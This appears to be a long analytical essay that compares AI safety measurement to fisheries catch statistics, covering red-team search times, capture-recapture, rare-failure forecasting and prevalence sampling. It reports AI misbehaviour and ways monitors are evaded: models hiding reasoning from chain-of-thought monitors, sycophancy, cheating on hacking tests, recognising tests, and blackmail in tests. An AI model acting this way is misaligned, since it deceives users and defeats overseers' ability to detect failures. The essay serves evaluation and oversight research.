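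Models have also gained more control over the reasoning they do write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that control was low across leading models and described this as reassuring. By December, the institute had found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do this over very long texts. A safety argument based on the March result would already need revising.

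OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, finds that models that predict text better after pretraining are also better at reasoning without writing it down. Some architecture changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

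But these two abilities are only indirect measures of how often a monitor would miss misconduct in practice, which is what matters. The OpenAI team calls them imperfect proxies. A model that can solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning may still write most of it out when it has no reason not to. The institute gave no data on how common hidden reasoning is in real use.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties monitors depend on are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. In May, the institute had warned that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of these properties. That warning describes a risk of flat metrics, but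 neither the institute nor OpenAI has documented a monitor whose detections stayed level while misconduct in deployment grew.

### An internal measure that fell while judges' scores stayed level

Safety can also be measured from what happens inside a model, without depending on what it writes. The *Alignment Quality Index* paper (2025) proposes a score based on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The score is high when the activations for safe and unsafe material form two well-separated clusters and low when the clusters overlap. The paper reports cases in which this score fell while ratings from AI models that grade replies stayed flat, and it interprets the fall as a sign of hidden misalignment.

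The disagreement between the judges and the internal score doesn't alone show which one is wrong, because neither is known to be proportional to the true quantity. The pattern resembles a hyperstable metric, with the judges as the trawlers and the internal score as the research survey. But a research survey is trusted because of how its sites are chosen, and the internal score has no such advantage.

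The paper supports its index partly by showing that it correlates with the judges' ratings. This is mildly encouraging, but it can't show that the index is right when the two differ, which is the only time the index would add anything to the ratings.

The clusters might also move closer together for harmless reasons. Further training can rearrange a model's activations without changing what it does. Conversely, a model could separate safe from unsafe requests perfectly and still comply with the unsafe ones.

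To validate the internal score convincingly, researchers would need to calculate it for many models before release, count those models' failures in real use, and show that the score predicts the failures better than the judges' ratings do on their own. The paper includes no failure rates from real use, so we don't know whether the score would pass this test. A fall in the index shows only that the activations have changed.

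### How the cases compare

Only Anthropic's experiment with chat and agentic tasks clearly meets all three conditions. The sycophancy release comes closest among the real events, but user approval was misleading for a reason other than the missing test.

| Case | Did a metric stay level or improve? | Was the behaviour worse by other evidence? | Was the choice of where to look the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
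| GPT-4o sycophancy | Yes, though OpenAI published no scores | Yes, in real use | Partly; OpenAI also trained on user approval |
| Long conversations | Unclear; one overall figure improved | Yes, by OpenAI's account, but without rates | Plausible but unproven |
| Chat training, agentic tasks | Yes, on chat tests | Yes, on agentic tests | Yes |
| Blackmail tests, new scenarios | Yes, on the original tests | Partly; there is no earlier measurement | Probably |
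| Fourth cybersecurity incident | No metric over time | Yes, one more incident | Yes |
| False police tip | No metric over time | Yes, one incident | Partly; the record was in the logs |
| Recognising tests | In some tests | Not established | No; the model's response to tests changes |
| Unwritten reasoning | Not shown | Not shown | No; the text reveals less |
| Alignment Quality Index | Yes, the judges' ratings | Only by an unvalidated measure | Unknown |

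## Does the effort needed to find a failure show how many remain?

Some red teams report a catch rate in the strict fisheries sense. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, scores automated testers on their "discovery rate", the number of distinct, confirmed vulnerabilities they find per unit of time. Other testers report the inverse, which is how long it takes to find one failure. If a model has N failures, and q is the chance that a tester finds any particular one in an hour, then on average

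hours per find ≈ 1 / (q × N)

The effort needed to find a failure is the reciprocal of the catch rate, so it has the same weakness. A longer search can mean that there are fewer failures or that each one is harder for this tester to find.

### A search that took 40 times as long

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading AI systems released six months apart. The institute's expert testers took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the older system and more than seven hours to find one for the newer system. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets past a system's safeguards for a wide range of forbidden requests. The UK government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations", although the two systems need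 not be successive versions of one model.

The result is good evidence that the newer system was harder for these testers to break. A plausible reason is that several companies had added safety training and real-time monitoring and were fixing known jailbreaks faster.

The time testers need to find a jailbreak doesn't show how many remain, because it is measured only to the first success. A 40-fold increase could mean that 39 out of 40 weaknesses were removed and the rest are as easy to find as before, or that none were removed and each became 40 times harder to find. The testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined, so each system had at least one.

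The two times also measure different work. For the older system, the testers looked up a published weakness and used it, but for the newer one they had to develop a new technique. The 10 minutes therefore leave out the time someone else spent discovering the weakness, much as catch per hour of trawling leaves out the time a skipper spends looking for fish. If someone published the newer jailbreak, the next tester might repeat it in minutes, even though the system hadn't changed.

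One search per system is also a very small sample. If searchers find failures at random at a steady average rate, search times like these are compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 1 to 1,600 (95% interval). Real search times probably vary less, because developing a new technique always takes some minimum amount of work, but the figure of 40 is still only a rough guide.

Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute, reports that finding a jailbreak for a single model took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer who tracked only the biological figure would greatly overestimate how well the whole model was defended.

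These times also don't apply to everyone, since the institute expects novices to take far longer than its experts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that red-teaming results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. Changing any of these can alter the time it takes to find a failure, even if the model's safeguards stay the same.

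Safeguards seem to have improved further in 2026. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and on attempts by internal and external testers. But like the institute's times, these results don't show how many weaknesses remain.

### Testers who improve

If better equipment makes fishing boats 3% more efficient each year, then after 24 years an hour of fishing catches as much as two hours did at the start, given the same number of fish.

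Automated testers can improve much faster. For example, the AI Security Institute improved the scaffold in its tests of hacking ability, which is the software that gives a model tools and instructions. With the better scaffold, reaching the same success rate took only about 13% as much generated text.

New models bring further gains. In late 2025, models still had low success rates on the second and third of nine stages in one of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. A year later, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest range the institute had built, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). Many of the skills used to break into a network probably carry over to finding safety failures in a model, though the tasks differ.

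In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes its capability test results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because further prompting, longer runs or a different scaffold could bring out behaviour that the tests missed. Dividing the number of failures found by the hours spent searching adjusts for the length of the search but not for the skill of the searchers.

The following invented figures show how skill and the number of failures can cancel out.

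| | Failures in the model | Chance of finding each one per hour | Finds per hour | Hours per find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 0.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Skill doubles, failures halve | 100 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| Skill doubles, failures unchanged | 200 | 1% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Skill unchanged, failures halve | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 2 |
| Skill halves, failures double | 400 | 0.25% | 1 | 1 |

When testers become twice as good and developers remove half the failures, hours per find don't change, so the developers' work seems to have achieved nothing. This error is less dangerous than the one in the last row, where failures double but hours per find stay the same because testers have become half as effective. Testers can become less effective if experienced people leave, or if old techniques stop working on a new model that has new weaknesses.

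A developer can separate the two effects by running the new tester on the old model as well. If it finds two failures an hour in the old model and one in the new model, the number of failures has halved, provided they are equally easy to find in both. This check works best with automated testers, because a person who has already studied the old model can't forget its weaknesses.

Attackers can use better search tools too. Experts needed seven hours with the methods of 2025, but a better automated tool could shorten that time even if the safeguards didn't change.

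### Estimating what two teams missed

Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two samples, so it doesn't require knowing how hard each team searched. In *The Undiscovered*, a column for computer security researchers, Geer (2015) explains the method with frogs. A biologist catches some frogs in a pond, marks them, releases them and catches a second batch a week later. The share of marked frogs in the second batch should roughly match their share in the whole pond.

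For AI failures, two teams test the same model independently. If they find n1 and n2 failures, with m in common, then

estimated total = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose one team finds 40 failures, another finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The first team has found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%. If it has also found 40% of all the failures, there are about 100 in total. The two lists contain 58 different failures, so about 42 remain undiscovered. This estimate is rough, and a standard correction for small samples puts the total at 97, with a 95% interval of about 65 to 130.

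Software engineers have used the method since at least 1993, when Vander Wiel and Votta applied it to design reviews at Bell Labs to estimate how many flaws the reviewers had missed. In 2004, Petersson and colleagues reviewed ten years of such research. Geer wanted to extend the method to security vulnerabilities, where the total matters for policy because fixing one vulnerability makes a program noticeably safer if it has six, but makes almost no difference if it has 6,000. In 2015, Geer knew of nobody who had applied the method to undiscovered vulnerabilities, and suggested hiring three or more independent teams to attack the same target.

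The main difficulty is that some failures are much easier to find than others. Suppose a model has 60 easy failures, which each team finds with probability 0.5, and 140 hard ones, which each team finds with probability 0.05.

| | Number | Expected finds, team A | Expected finds, team B | Expected on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy failures | 60 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Hard failures | 140 | 7 | 7 | 0.35 |
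| All | 200 | 37 | 37 | 15.35 |

The formula gives 37 × 37 / 15.35, or about 89 failures, when the true number is 200. The teams have found about 59 different failures between them, so the developer believes 30 remain when 141 actually do. The estimate is too low because both teams keep finding the same easy failures, and a larger overlap makes the formula give a smaller total.

Vander Wiel and Votta suggested sorting flaws into groups that are about equally easy to find and making a separate estimate for each. With average figures from the example, this gives the correct totals of 60 easy failures and 140 hard ones. But each estimate requires at least one failure in the group to appear on both teams' lists. Hard failures, which the developer most needs to count, are the least likely to do so. In the example, there is a 70% chance that the teams have no hard failure in common, in which case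 the formula divides by zero.

### Using the decline in finds

Geer also describes a method that uses the catch rate directly. A biologist catches frogs for a set time, removes them, then repeats the search for the same length of time. If the second catch is smaller, the size of the drop indicates how many there were to begin with:

estimated total = n1² / (n1 − n2)

If the two catches are 78 and 57 frogs, the pond originally held about 290. The equivalent for AI is to test a model, fix every failure the testers find, and test it again with equal effort. This is the most direct way to estimate how many failures remain from how hard they are to find.

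It has the same bias. In the model with 200 failures, a team finds 37 in the first round. After developers fix those, it finds 21.65 on average in the second, and the estimate is again 89. The two estimates agree because the average drop between rounds equals the number of failures the team would have found twice if nobody had fixed them. The number of finds falls quickly as the easy failures are fixed, while most of the hard ones remain.

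The method also requires that fixes create no new failures and that testers' skill stays the same. Geer suggests that if software patches keep appearing at a steady rate, flaws may be so numerous that fixing them hardly reduces the total. But the rate could also stay steady while the number of flaws fell, if testers kept getting better at finding them.

### Teams that are not independent

Capture-recapture also gives the wrong estimate when the teams' searches aren't independent. Two teams that start from the same published list of weaknesses, or use the same AI model to write their attacks, will overlap more than independent teams would, so the estimate will be too low. Suppose both search only the same half of a model's task areas, which contains 100 of its 200 failures, and each finds 40 of them, with about 16 in common. The estimate is 100, which is correct for the areas they searched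 but leaves out the failures elsewhere. If the teams instead agree to divide the areas between them, they will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high.

Such dependence can badly distort the result. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used the method to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from every log, in an experiment where the true count was known. In the main test, which combined two logs with a record of the system's final state, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. With only the two logs, which had lost data in the same outages, the interval contained it in 10 of the 277. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their records.

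Simulations of other kinds of loss were more troubling, because the errors couldn't be detected from the estimates. In one, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that couldn't be inferred from the final state. The share of intervals containing the true count fell from about 95% to 19%, but the intervals barely widened. Theodoro therefore concludes that people should judge whether the method applies by examining how the records are made.

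The study estimates the number of unlogged actions, not safety failures, but the same advice seems right for red teams. A developer should ask whether the teams shared tools, training or lists of known weaknesses before relying on the overlap in their findings. Even when teams work independently, the estimate tends to be too low because some failures are easier to find than others, so it is better to treat it as a rough minimum.

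### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Counting failures is of little use when a test finds none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a particular harmful behaviour. The same prompt can produce a safe answer one time and a harmful one another because a language model chooses its words partly at random. A prompt with a chance of one in 10,000 will almost certainly pass an ordinary test, but it is closer to failing than one with a chance of one in a billion.

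The researchers found that with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks toward zero by a roughly constant proportion. Suppose the highest probability is about one in a million among 10 prompts and one in 10,000 among 100. The logarithm has then shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If the pattern continues, it will be about −2.7 among 1,000 prompts and −1.8 among 10,000, which are probabilities of about one in 460 and one in 60. The researchers fit this pattern to the ten highest values in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

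Most of the misuse experiments used prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computing, the researchers usually calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer for each substance. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and a low forecast gives false reassurance.

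A factor of ten is a wide margin, but an ordinary test with no failures gives no such forecast. The larger limitation is that Jones and colleagues assume test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Their method can extend a test to many more prompts of the same kind, but it can't reveal failures in a type of task that the test leaves out, so it doesn't solve the problem of testers keeping to the same areas.

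In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much testers can miss when they sample only one answer to each request. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and compared the results from one answer per request with those from 10,000.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
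|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4 look almost equally safe with one try, since their scores correspond to five and three harmful answers, but the difference is large with 10,000 tries. The last column matters for popular services, where many people send similar requests, and for anyone who keeps trying. It is not a production rate, because few users ask the same thing 10,000 times.

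Asking every question 10,000 times takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model to make it misbehave more often, collect its harmful answers, and weight each by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the copy writes a certain answer once in 10 tries and the original would write it once in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from ordinary repeated sampling.

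This method needs access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so an outside tester usually can't apply it to a commercial model. Angell and colleagues tested it only on small models that answer without extended reasoning. They also found that rewording a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, even when the new wording wasn't meant to trick the model. A very precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the risk from another.

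### How much a clean result can prove

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test result should change someone's mind. Suppose a developer is unsure whether a model fails at some rate p or at only half that rate. If a test of n independent prompts finds no failures, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n

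A factor near 1 means the result hardly matters. The table applies this to a test with 520 prompts, the same number as AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

| Higher rate p | Odds after no failures | Odds after exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | × 0.07 | × 0.15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | × 0.77 | × 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | × 0.97 | × 1.9 |

When failures are common, finding none is strong evidence for the lower failure rate. Finding only one still favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would have produced about five. When failures are rare, finding none is almost no evidence either way, but finding one nearly doubles the odds that the model has the higher rate.

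Kaur derives a limit from this. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if p is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For comparison, graders flagged extremist replies from GPT-5 in ChatGPT at a rate of 0.1 per 100,000. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, but it is useful because a developer can do the calculation before running a test.

Effort can also look greater than it is. Many test prompts are variations on one another, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse its variants. Kaur calculates that 1,000 prompts in groups of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 290 independent prompts. When an expert red-teamer adapts each attempt to the previous one, the whole campaign counts as one trial.

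One campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts if it succeeds much more often against unsafe models than safe ones. In Kaur's illustration, if a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones fails, that failure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a failure rate of one in 1,000. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of both, its failure provides no evidence. The AI Security Institute's testers broke every system they examined, so another success would be little evidence of whether a system was better than the others. The time they needed is more informative, despite its weaknesses.

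To find out how well a campaign distinguishes models that have the problem from models that don't, testers have to try it on a model known to have the problem. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the results. If the model being tested behaves better when it recognises a test, the campaign is less informative than this check suggests.

Kaur's limit applies to tests that record only whether each independent trial failed. Importance sampling and elicitation probabilities partly avoid this limit by measuring how close a model came to failing, but only for the researchers' prompts or similar ones. Without an assumption connecting test prompts to real use, a clean result sets no upper limit on failures in deployment. When Kaur compared AdvBench and another popular benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts were more than three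 times as similar to one another as to the queries. The benchmark prompts may be closer to what real attackers write, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

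## How can a flat metric be checked, and what should be measured instead?

A developer whose safety score has stayed flat across several models can start checking the score with data it already has. Each of the following checks can reveal a particular fault in the score, but none can prove that safety has held steady.

### Checks on existing data

The most direct check is to plot the score against an independent measure of the same failure, such as how often it occurs in production, with one point for each model and both axes on a log scale. The slope of the fitted line is an estimate of b. Developers rarely have enough models to estimate the slope reliably, as the three-point fits to OpenAI's data showed, but even a short series can show a release where the two measures moved in opposite directions.

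Another safety benchmark is a poor check on a flat one, because safety benchmarks overlap so much that they will tend to agree even when they all miss the same failure. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, applied a statistical method from exam design to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. Three factors explained most of the variation between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is and how it handles harm that depends on context. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate the full score.

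A developer can also sort the test prompts and a sample of real conversations into the same task areas, then compare how much of each falls in each area. If long coding tasks make up 30% of use but only 1% of the test, a flat score provides almost no information about them. This comparison reveals gaps in coverage, but not whether failures in those gaps have increased. It can also miss gaps if the areas are too broad, since a test full of short coding questions would seem to cover coding even if it had few long tasks.

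Sampling is preferential when the choice of where to measure depends on the quantity being measured. *A fast Monte Carlo test for preferential sampling* (2020) presents a way to detect this in existing data. Some earlier tests relied on the idea that if people chose their sampling sites without regard to the quantity, closely spaced sites should not have systematically higher or lower values than isolated ones. An AI developer could similarly check whether the areas with the most test prompts also have the highest failure rates, but this check would leave out areas with no prompts.

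Testers can record whether each failure they find is new or a repeat. A rule developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next find will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of finds. If testers have 200 finds and ten types have turned up only once, the chance is about 5%. A low figure means testers have little left to discover by searching the same way. Like capture-recapture, the rule doesn't cover failures where nobody searched.

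A score that stays at zero for several models, as on OpenAI's extremism test, can hide a decline in safety. Harder prompts can move the score off zero, but they also make new scores not comparable with earlier ones, so a developer who changes the prompts should run the older models on the new ones too.

One confirmed user report of a failure that the tests missed proves that the tests have a gap, but the number of reports is a much weaker guide to whether failures are becoming more common. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates prevalence, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content. Across Pinterest's policies, prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. Many people never report what they see, and some were looking for the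 forbidden content. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for dangerous instructions and gets them has no reason to report it.

Facebook (2021) gives a similar warning about its proactive rate, the share of removed content that the company found before any user reported it. That rate had passed 97% for hate speech. If Facebook finds 970 posts itself and users report another 30, the rate is 97% whether 100 or 100,000 more posts went unnoticed. The company therefore treats prevalence as its most important metric.

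Automated monitors have the same blind spot. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a monitor to count how often models broke the rules of its hacking tests. AISI estimated the monitor's miss rate from cases people had identified by hand, and it treats the counts as lower bounds. If people and the monitor overlook the same kind of cheating, the estimated miss rate won't include it.

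### Bad conversations that the filter doesn't flag

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations a month, and an automatic filter flags 10,000 of them. Reviewers find that 20% of the flagged conversations and 0.2% of the rest are bad. The rate among unflagged conversations then doubles.

| | Flagged | Unflagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Bad at first | 2,000 (20%) | 1,980 (0.2%) | 3,980 |
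| Bad after the change | 2,000 (20%) | 3,960 (0.4%) | 5,960 |

The total number of bad conversations rises by half, while the number of flagged conversations that are bad stays at 2,000. That count has an exponent of 0 as an index of the total. Reviewing every flagged conversation twice would not change this.

Stratified sampling solves this problem by dividing the traffic into groups, sampling each group at a known rate and scaling the results back up. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 random conversations from each group. Each flagged conversation in the sample then represents 10, and each unflagged one represents 990. On average, the reviewers find 200 bad conversations in the first group and two in the second:

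estimated total = 200 × 10 + 2 × 990 = 3,980

After the change, they find four in the second group on average, and the estimate rises to 5,960. The method is right on average, but a single month's estimate can be far off. If they find two, the 95% interval runs from about 240 to 7,150 bad unflagged conversations, compared with about 1,750 to 2,250 bad flagged ones. Even after the rate of bad conversations in the unflagged group doubles, the new sample has more than a one-in-four chance of containing no more of them than the old one did.

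Splitting the reviews equally between flagged and unflagged conversations is also inefficient. At the original rates, it estimates the total no more precisely than a random sample of 2,000 conversations from all the traffic. The best split is about 170 flagged conversations and 1,830 unflagged ones, which reduces the typical error by nearly a quarter. Reviewers will find fewer bad conversations this way, so a team that judges itself by finds per day will be tempted to review mostly flagged ones.

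A sample of 20,000 unflagged conversations would contain about 40 bad ones and narrow the interval for that group to roughly 1,400 to 2,700. Few companies would pay people to read so many, so AI models do most of the grading, and they make mistakes. If p is the true rate, r the share of bad cases that the grader catches and f the share of good cases that it wrongly marks as bad, then

measured rate = r × p + f × (1 − p)

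Dobi and colleagues point out that false positives dominate when violations are rare. If p and f are both 0.1%, about half of all detections are wrong. The same formula implies that false positives can make even a random sample hyperstable. With r at 90% and f at 0.1%, doubling the true rate from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the measured rate from 0.19% to 0.28%. The measured rate therefore rises by 47% instead of 100%, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.56.

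Rearranging the formula corrects the estimate:

p = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

The correction is accurate only if the values of r and f are. If f is 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 harmless conversations would contain one false positive on average, which is too few to estimate f well. Pinterest estimates both error rates on items from the same random sampling scheme, because a convenient set of examples may be easier or harder to grade than what users see. It usually reports the uncorrected rate and applies the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate or when the grader's bias becomes as large as the changes the company wants to detect.

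### Finding failures and measuring trends

Finding new failures and measuring how common they are require different samples. To find failures, a team should search where they seem likely, follow hunches and change its methods often. Measuring a trend requires constant methods and a sample chosen without regard to where failures are expected. One team can do both, but it shouldn't use the number of failures found by searching as the trend.

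When red teamers discover a new kind of misbehaviour, the developer can write instructions for a grader to detect it, then run the grader on stored random samples of conversations with earlier models. This gives an immediate estimate of how often the misbehaviour occurred in production and how that rate has changed. The prompts that exposed the misbehaviour are useful for checking a repair, but adding them to the sample used to track the trend would make the rate seem to jump.

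A uniform sample of real use, or a deployment simulation for an unreleased model, can serve as the research survey. The developer has to choose whether to sample assistant turns or whole conversations. Sampling turns makes a conversation with 100 replies 100 times as likely to appear as one with a single reply. Sampling conversations instead gives long ones much less weight, which matters if safeguards weaken as conversations grow. Reporting both rates would show the difference.

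A fixed prompt set helps distinguish changes in the model from changes in what users ask. It works best if the developer draws the prompts at random from real use, keeps them out of training and reruns an old model each time. If the old model's score moves by more than chance would explain, the graders or the software have probably changed. The set will go out of date, so the developer should replace part of it now and then and run both versions of the set for one release. The developer can also easily repeat a surprising measurement, whereas the assessors who saw the freak cod survey of 1986 had to wait for later surveys.

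For rare failures, a weighted sample makes better use of the graders' time. Pinterest gives each item a chance of selection proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant)

It then divides each result by the item's chance of selection, which corrects for sampling risky items more often. The small constant keeps every item's chance above zero. Without it, items with a risk score of zero could never be sampled, and no weighting could correct for their absence. The risk score affects only which items are selected, not how they are judged, so if the model that produces it gets worse, the estimates become less precise but not biased. Meta also samples likely violations more heavily for certain rules when it estimates prevalence on Facebook and Instagram.

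Weighted estimates can swing sharply because one bad item that was unlikely to be selected may represent thousands of others. When Pinterest's system raises an alert, staff have the grader relabel the same items and send the most influential ones to experts before accepting the change as real.

This weighting works because Pinterest knows each item's chance of selection. Nobody knows these chances for prompts that testers collected because they had caused trouble. A developer could still reweight such prompts to resemble real use, but a study of heather in Britain suggests that this would only partly work. In *Descriptive inference using large, unrepresentative nonprobability samples*, Boyd, Stewart and Pescott estimated how widespread heather was from volunteers' plant records and compared the estimates with maps based mainly on satellite data, which they treated as the truth. They adjusted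 for the volunteers' choice of sites in six ways. Most of the adjustments brought the estimates closer to the truth, but the standard uncertainty intervals generally still missed it.

### Remedies from fisheries

A common mistake in analyzing catch records is to divide the total catch by the total effort across all grounds, which gives the most weight to the grounds where boats spent the most time. Walters recommends calculating a catch rate for each ground and weighting it by the ground's size. The same mistake can reverse a trend in AI testing if task areas are weighted by how much they were tested instead of by their share of real use.

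| | Failures in area A | Failures in area B | All failures ÷ all prompts | Weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% of 200 prompts | 10% of 800 prompts | 8.4% | 6% |
| New model | 3% of 700 prompts | 15% of 300 prompts | 6.6% | 9% |

The new model is worse in both areas, but the pooled rate falls because testers moved most of their effort to the safer area. Weighting each area's rate by its share of use gives the right answer, and it requires only a record of which area each prompt came from.

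Weighting can't help where there are no prompts. For patches of sea without catch data, Walters suggests estimating the missing values from other years, neighbouring patches, conditions such as water temperature, or a model of how fish move. All of these involve judgement, as does leaving the patches out. A developer could likewise estimate missing failure rates from similar tasks, though an update can change the failure rate on one kind of task without affecting similar ones.

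Walters's other suggestion may be more useful for AI. Where catch rates might be hyperstable, a cheap survey over a wide area that records only whether fish are present may be enough to fill the gaps. Similarly, a developer could run 300 automated prompts in each neglected task area. Each set would have about a 95% chance of exposing a failure that occurs on 1% of such prompts, and the results would show which areas deserve a closer look.

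A more ambitious approach is to model the choice of sampling sites itself. Diggle, Menezes and Su (2009), in *Geostatistical Inference Under Preferential Sampling*, let the density of sampling sites depend on the quantity that people want to measure:

density of sites at x = exp(α + β × S(x))

Here S(x) is how far the quantity at place x lies above or below its average, and β is the strength of the preference, with 0 meaning that people sample without regard to the quantity. When β is 2, a place one unit above average gets about seven times as many sites as an average place. In simulations with β at 2 and a true mean of 4, the standard method overestimated the value at a central point by about 1.0 on average. It had no detectable bias when sites were chosen at random.

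Diggle and colleagues then applied the model to lead pollution in Galicia, in northern Spain. A 1997 survey had concentrated on some parts of the region, while a survey in 2000 used a nearly regular grid. The average lead concentration in moss was 4.7 micrograms per gram in the first survey and 2.2 in the second. The estimate of β was negative, which means that the first survey had favoured cleaner places. Allowing for this raised the highest concentration on the 1997 map from 6.0 to 7.7 and supported the conclusion that pollution had really fallen.

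The correction relied heavily on the second survey. When Diggle and colleagues fitted the model to the 1997 data alone, they could not measure the uncertainty in β reliably. A developer who has only red-team results would probably face the same difficulty, because a high failure rate could mean either that the model fails often or that the testers were good at choosing inputs that make it fail.

Fisheries scientists now combine the two kinds of data in one model. *A Zero-Inflated Spatio-Temporal Model for Integrating Fishery-Dependent and Independent Data* (Silva, Menezes and colleagues, 2025) does this for sardines off Portugal, using yearly acoustic surveys and commercial catches from 2013 to 2018. The model allows skippers' preference for good grounds to change from year to year, as it might when quotas change, and accounts for differences in catchability between vessels.

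*Combining scientific survey and commercial catch data to map fish distribution* found that when commercial data far outnumber survey data, the survey adds little in heavily fished areas, but it adds information where boats seldom go and provides an independent check on the combined model. A small random sample of real conversations could similarly add information where red-teamers seldom test and provide an independent check on a model built mostly from their results. But the fish models depend on distances between places, so a developer would first need an equivalent measure of how similar two prompts are.

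### The smallest rate a sample can detect

If a random sample of n conversations contains no failures, the true rate is probably below 3/n. At a true rate p, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A clean sample of 1,000 is therefore consistent with a rate of up to 300 per 100,000, nearly five times GPT-5.4's rate of harassing replies. A clean sample of 100,000 lowers the limit to 3 per 100,000. If the grader catches only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. The rule applies only to the kind of use the sample represents.

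Detecting a change takes more data than ruling out a high rate. A developer needs roughly 235,000 conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 20 failures per 100,000, and nearly 800,000 with each to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 15.

Finding a new type of failure is harder still, because nobody has written a grader for it. Before examining GPT-5.4's production data, Williams and colleagues calculated the lowest rate at which their automated audit could rule out new types of misalignment. They assumed that the audit would notice any type that occurred at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new types. With about 700,000 turns, the lowest rate was about 2.9 per 100,000 turns. A failure at that rate occurs about 20 times in the sample on average, and has only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times.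 The chance of missing any of ten such types is therefore at most 5%.

The audit found no new type, but this result depends on the assumption that the audit would notice a pattern after ten occurrences. If it needed 30, the threshold would be about 6.6 per 100,000. The evidence that the audit works is that it retrospectively detected calculator hacking, which was fairly common. Even at a rate of 2.9 per 100,000, a service that writes a billion replies a day would produce about 29,000 failures a day.

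Catastrophic failures could be much rarer. If one occurs once in every 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has about a 90% chance of missing it, and the developer would need about 30 million for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling as a remedy. Suppose all such failures occur in the riskiest 1% of conversations, and a filter can identify that 1%. The failure rate in that group is then one in 100,000, so a sample of 1 million conversations from it would contain about ten failures.

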